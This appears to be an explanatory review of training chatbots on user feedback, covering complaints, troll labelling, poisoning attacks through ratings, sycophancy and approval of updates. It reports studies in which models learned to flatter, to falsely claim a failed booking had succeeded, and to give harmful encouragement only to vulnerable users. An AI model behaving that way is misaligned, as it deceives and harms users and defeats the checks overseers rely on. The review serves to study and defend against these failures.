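Praise was a poor guide to good answers. In the LMSYS dataset, requests that led to praise scored 0.18 on a measure of how specific and demanding a request is, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In many cases, users were praising the chatbot for breaking its rules at their request. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were slightly better than average.

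Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each request that had led to a complaint, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. Two smaller models then learned to give the new answer to the original request. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench consists of short questions, while the requests in WildBench are about five times as long and more complex.

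| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna / Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| The same, but written with the complaint | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on short questions but made answers to detailed ones worse. This may be because the model learned to answer a request as if the user had already sent the next message. Guessing at unstated wishes can help with a short question, but a detailed request already contains most of what the user wants, so guesses are more likely to conflict with it.

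Jin and colleagues got much better results from WildChat with RLHI, which also rewrites answers in response to comments. But they selected users who gave meaningful feedback, and their main test partly measured how well answers suited the individual user. They also found that training on pairs of better and worse answers worked better than only imitating the rewrites, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' method. RLHI also lost most of its gain when it didn't filter out bad rewrites, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to.

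Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual tests also hide the value of comments. They had models revise answers that had led to complaints in real conversations. Qwen3-8B fixed the problem in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it, while Gemini 3 Flash fixed it in 89% and 70%. For the cases in which only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, the researchers asked a stronger model which revision was better, without showing it the complaint. It chose the fixed one 54% of the time for Qwen and only 34% of the time for Gemini.

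These figures are somewhat unreliable because a model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's. But they point to a drawback of filtering. A judge model can remove bad rewrites, but it may also remove corrections it couldn't have produced itself, which are often the most worth learning.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also kept only the complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question. A model classified 47.9% of the complaints as meeting this criterion. A user's request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, didn't meet it.

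Mistakes in choosing training examples can add up quickly when a system retrains often. Kongsilp tested small models that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. In a simulated shop, one version used a separate model to read users' reactions. That model mistook polite remarks about failures for approval, and three of the version's five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Across 97 two-week runs, final results tended to be worse when failed attempts made up a larger share of the training examples (rank correlation −0.81).

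A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of a system given the true outcomes. But it accepted few lessons, and by day 60 it did no better than a model that judged its own work. Checking for a clear verdict also can't help when users don't know what happened. In simulated customer service, where customers couldn't see the company's records, 80% of the lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

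### Hostile teachers

Some people deliberately teach a chatbot bad behaviour. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to recognise such "trolls". In their main experiment, a model learns to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones using 200 labelled examples, about ten from each user. Half the users are honest, and the other half give the wrong label 80% of the time.

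The defences begin by dividing the data into parts. A model trains on all but one part and predicts the labels in the remaining one, and this repeats until every example has a prediction. If a user's label disagrees with the prediction, it is suspicious. The system can remove suspicious examples, remove everything from users who have too many of them, or do both. It can also give each example a trust score,

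α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels),

where trust is the probability that the model gives to the user's label. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users each give a label with a trust of 0.6. If the first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second's average 0.2, the scores are 0.75 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps only the first user's label.

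| Error rate after training | Honest users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Trust scores | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove exactly the wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against ordinary trolls, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. But nearly half of the examples it removed were fine.

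Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all safe. All four defences in the table did worse against them than no defence at all. The model probably also classified the messages as safe, so the trolls' labels looked correct, and no honest user had supplied similar messages with the right label.

Ju and colleagues also tested messages from the public version of BlenderBot 3. Crowd workers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Considering a user's other messages again made it easier to find the bad ones. But such trust scores partly measure agreement with other users, so they may penalise an expert who knows more than they do, or someone with unusual but reasonable preferences.

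A more determined attacker can choose what the model learns. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write requests and rate the answers. When 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%.

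The number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the false news still succeeded 73% of the time. A company therefore can't rely on its many honest users to outweigh an attacker. But the false facts rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words, showing up in only 16% of answers even when half of 10,000 examples were hostile. Insecure code was a more serious problem, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with the 200 examples.

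The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so such a test wouldn't reveal the attack. A company could limit how many ratings it uses from each account, but it would lose data from its most helpful users, and an attacker could open more accounts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) works on a mathematical guarantee against attackers who adapt as the system learns. Its test on helpfulness ratings used a linear reward model, which is much simpler than a full chatbot.

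### Answers that please

Honest users can also teach a model to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with people or praise them when it should disagree. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

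OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made it worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed.

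The tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It now plans to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if other measurements look good.

People's preference for agreement seems too weak to explain such a large change alone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. The difference was smaller in one of the other collections and slightly larger in the third, and much of it came from cases where the user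 was right.

But training can amplify a weak preference, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The usual method rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If training fully optimises this objective, each answer's probability becomes proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / β),

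where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model is equally likely to agree with a user or correct them, and people prefer agreement 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this exactly gives agreement a lead of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, agreement becomes *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as correction, so the model agrees 88% of the time.

### Manipulating the people who can be manipulated

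In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training on user ratings can teach a model worse behavior than flattery. They repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use and to agree with extreme political views.

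These simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often such behaviour would arise with real people. In a more realistic version, only 2% of the users who came for emotional support rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

A made-up example shows why this can happen. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Honest advice gets a thumbs up from 30% of them and 70% of other users, while harmful encouragement gets one from 90% of them and 10% of other users. A model that gives everyone honest advice has an approval rate of 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 69.2%. A model that gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users, and honest advice to the rest, has a rate of 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 70.4%. A company that compared the two models by average rating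 would see the second as a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two defences. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the emotional-support setting. It did improve the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could give developers a false sense of safety. The other defence was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, a kind of deception that is harder to detect.

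### Whether written corrections are safer

A written correction is easier to check than a thumbs up. If a user says an office has moved to Leeds, the system can look for evidence of the move before learning it. But a correction also gives the model a specific claim to learn, so a wrong one can do more damage than a wrong rating.

Recent experiments suggest that models are often bad at telling correct feedback from misleading feedback. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges such as "I think you are wrong" could make models abandon correct answers but didn't help them repair wrong ones. On short factual questions, a user's suggested answer influenced models much more than the disagreement itself. A specific correction can therefore help a model fix a mistake, but it can also lead the model to adopt the user's wrong answer.

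Agents that store corrections as notes can also learn users' mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models with a memory of past conversations were given questions they had initially got wrong. When the stored conversations contained the right information, the models corrected themselves 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science questions. But the stored conversations also led them to adopt users' false beliefs. This happened much less often when the user had later admitted the mistake, so it helps to store how a disagreement ended as well as what the user first said.

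Personal information about users can also make models agree with them too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching description of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. RLHI uses such descriptions to make answers fit the user, so it would be worth testing for the same effect.

Training a model against sycophancy can also make it harder to correct. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure, such as "are you sure?", from evidence, such as a reference that contains the answer. A model should resist pressure and respond to evidence, but this training can weaken its response to both. Developers therefore need to test afterward whether the model still responds to evidence, as well as whether it resists pressure.

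Written corrections seem safer if the system checks them against something other than the user's confidence. Otherwise, they have many of the same problems as ratings. For example, if a user wants flattery, the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would presumably teach the model to flatter. None of these studies trained the same model on ratings and on written corrections from the same people, which would be the most direct test.

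### People who don't give feedback

Most users never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied an assistant for software developers and found ratings on only 0.6% of turns and in only 2% of conversations. With so few ratings, a small group of enthusiastic users can have a large influence. A survey of ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that the feedback buttons appeal more to frequent users and people who know about AI.

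Ratings may also miss the most serious problems. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to rate unhelpful answers, but some looked for another way to report answers they considered potentially harmful. If these reports go to a different team, the training data may contain many more complaints about unhelpful answers than about harmful ones.

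Reading users' reactions from their messages covers more people. In the study of developers, this was possible for about 83% of turns. But a third of the conversations had only one user message, and so no reaction to read. These users may have been fully satisfied or may have given up.

People would still disagree even if a system collected feedback from everyone. Jin and colleagues analysed 5,000 WildChat users and found that 60% preferred expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers that beginners could understand. A shared model that follows the majority would serve the second group badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer can even reverse depending on who is asked. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Participants in a dataset designed to include diverse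 people from five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

Companies can recruit a more representative group of raters or give more weight to users who rarely respond. Suppose beginners are half of all users but provide only 10% of the ratings. Each of their ratings should then count five times as much as in a simple average, and each rating from the others about 0.56 times as much. This weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few beginners, so it is more vulnerable to mistakes and trolls. It also assumes that the beginners who give ratings resemble those who don't.

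### Who approves the lessons

When engineers choose training data by hand, someone can explain why each example is there. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method can update a model after every user message, and Cursor can update its coding agent several times a day. People approve the general procedure but not the individual examples, and many users won't know that their words have changed the system for others.

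Reviewing every lesson would take too long. At one minute each, 100,000 lessons would take one person about 42 working weeks. Reviewing a sample is faster but can miss a pattern. If 100 hostile examples are hidden among 10,000 ordinary ones, a reviewer who checks 200 at random has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. But the reviewer would see only about two on average, and a single plausible piece of false news may not look suspicious. Grouping lessons by account and subject would make the pattern much easier to notice, but the company would have to record who taught what.

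The alternative is to test the trained model before releasing it. Tests can detect lost skills and known kinds of bad behaviour, but only those somebody thought to look for. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, general tests missed most of the harm because the model behaved badly only with certain users. The researchers suggest also inspecting the model's answers in the kinds of conversation it was trained on. Outsiders usually can't do this because only the company has those conversations.

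Some problems will still reach users, so the company needs a way to undo an update. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt to limit the harm, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. This was relatively easy because the problem appeared within days. If a model learns a harmful behavior and nobody notices for a hundred small updates, restoring the last safe version also removes everything useful the model has learned since.

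A sensible compromise would make approval depend on how many people a lesson affects. An agent can save one user's preference for short answers in a note that the user can read and delete. A new fact, or a change in how the agent writes code for everyone, should require independent evidence and a person's approval. This would slow learning about rare tasks, where there may be only one user who knows the answer and nobody at the company who can check it.
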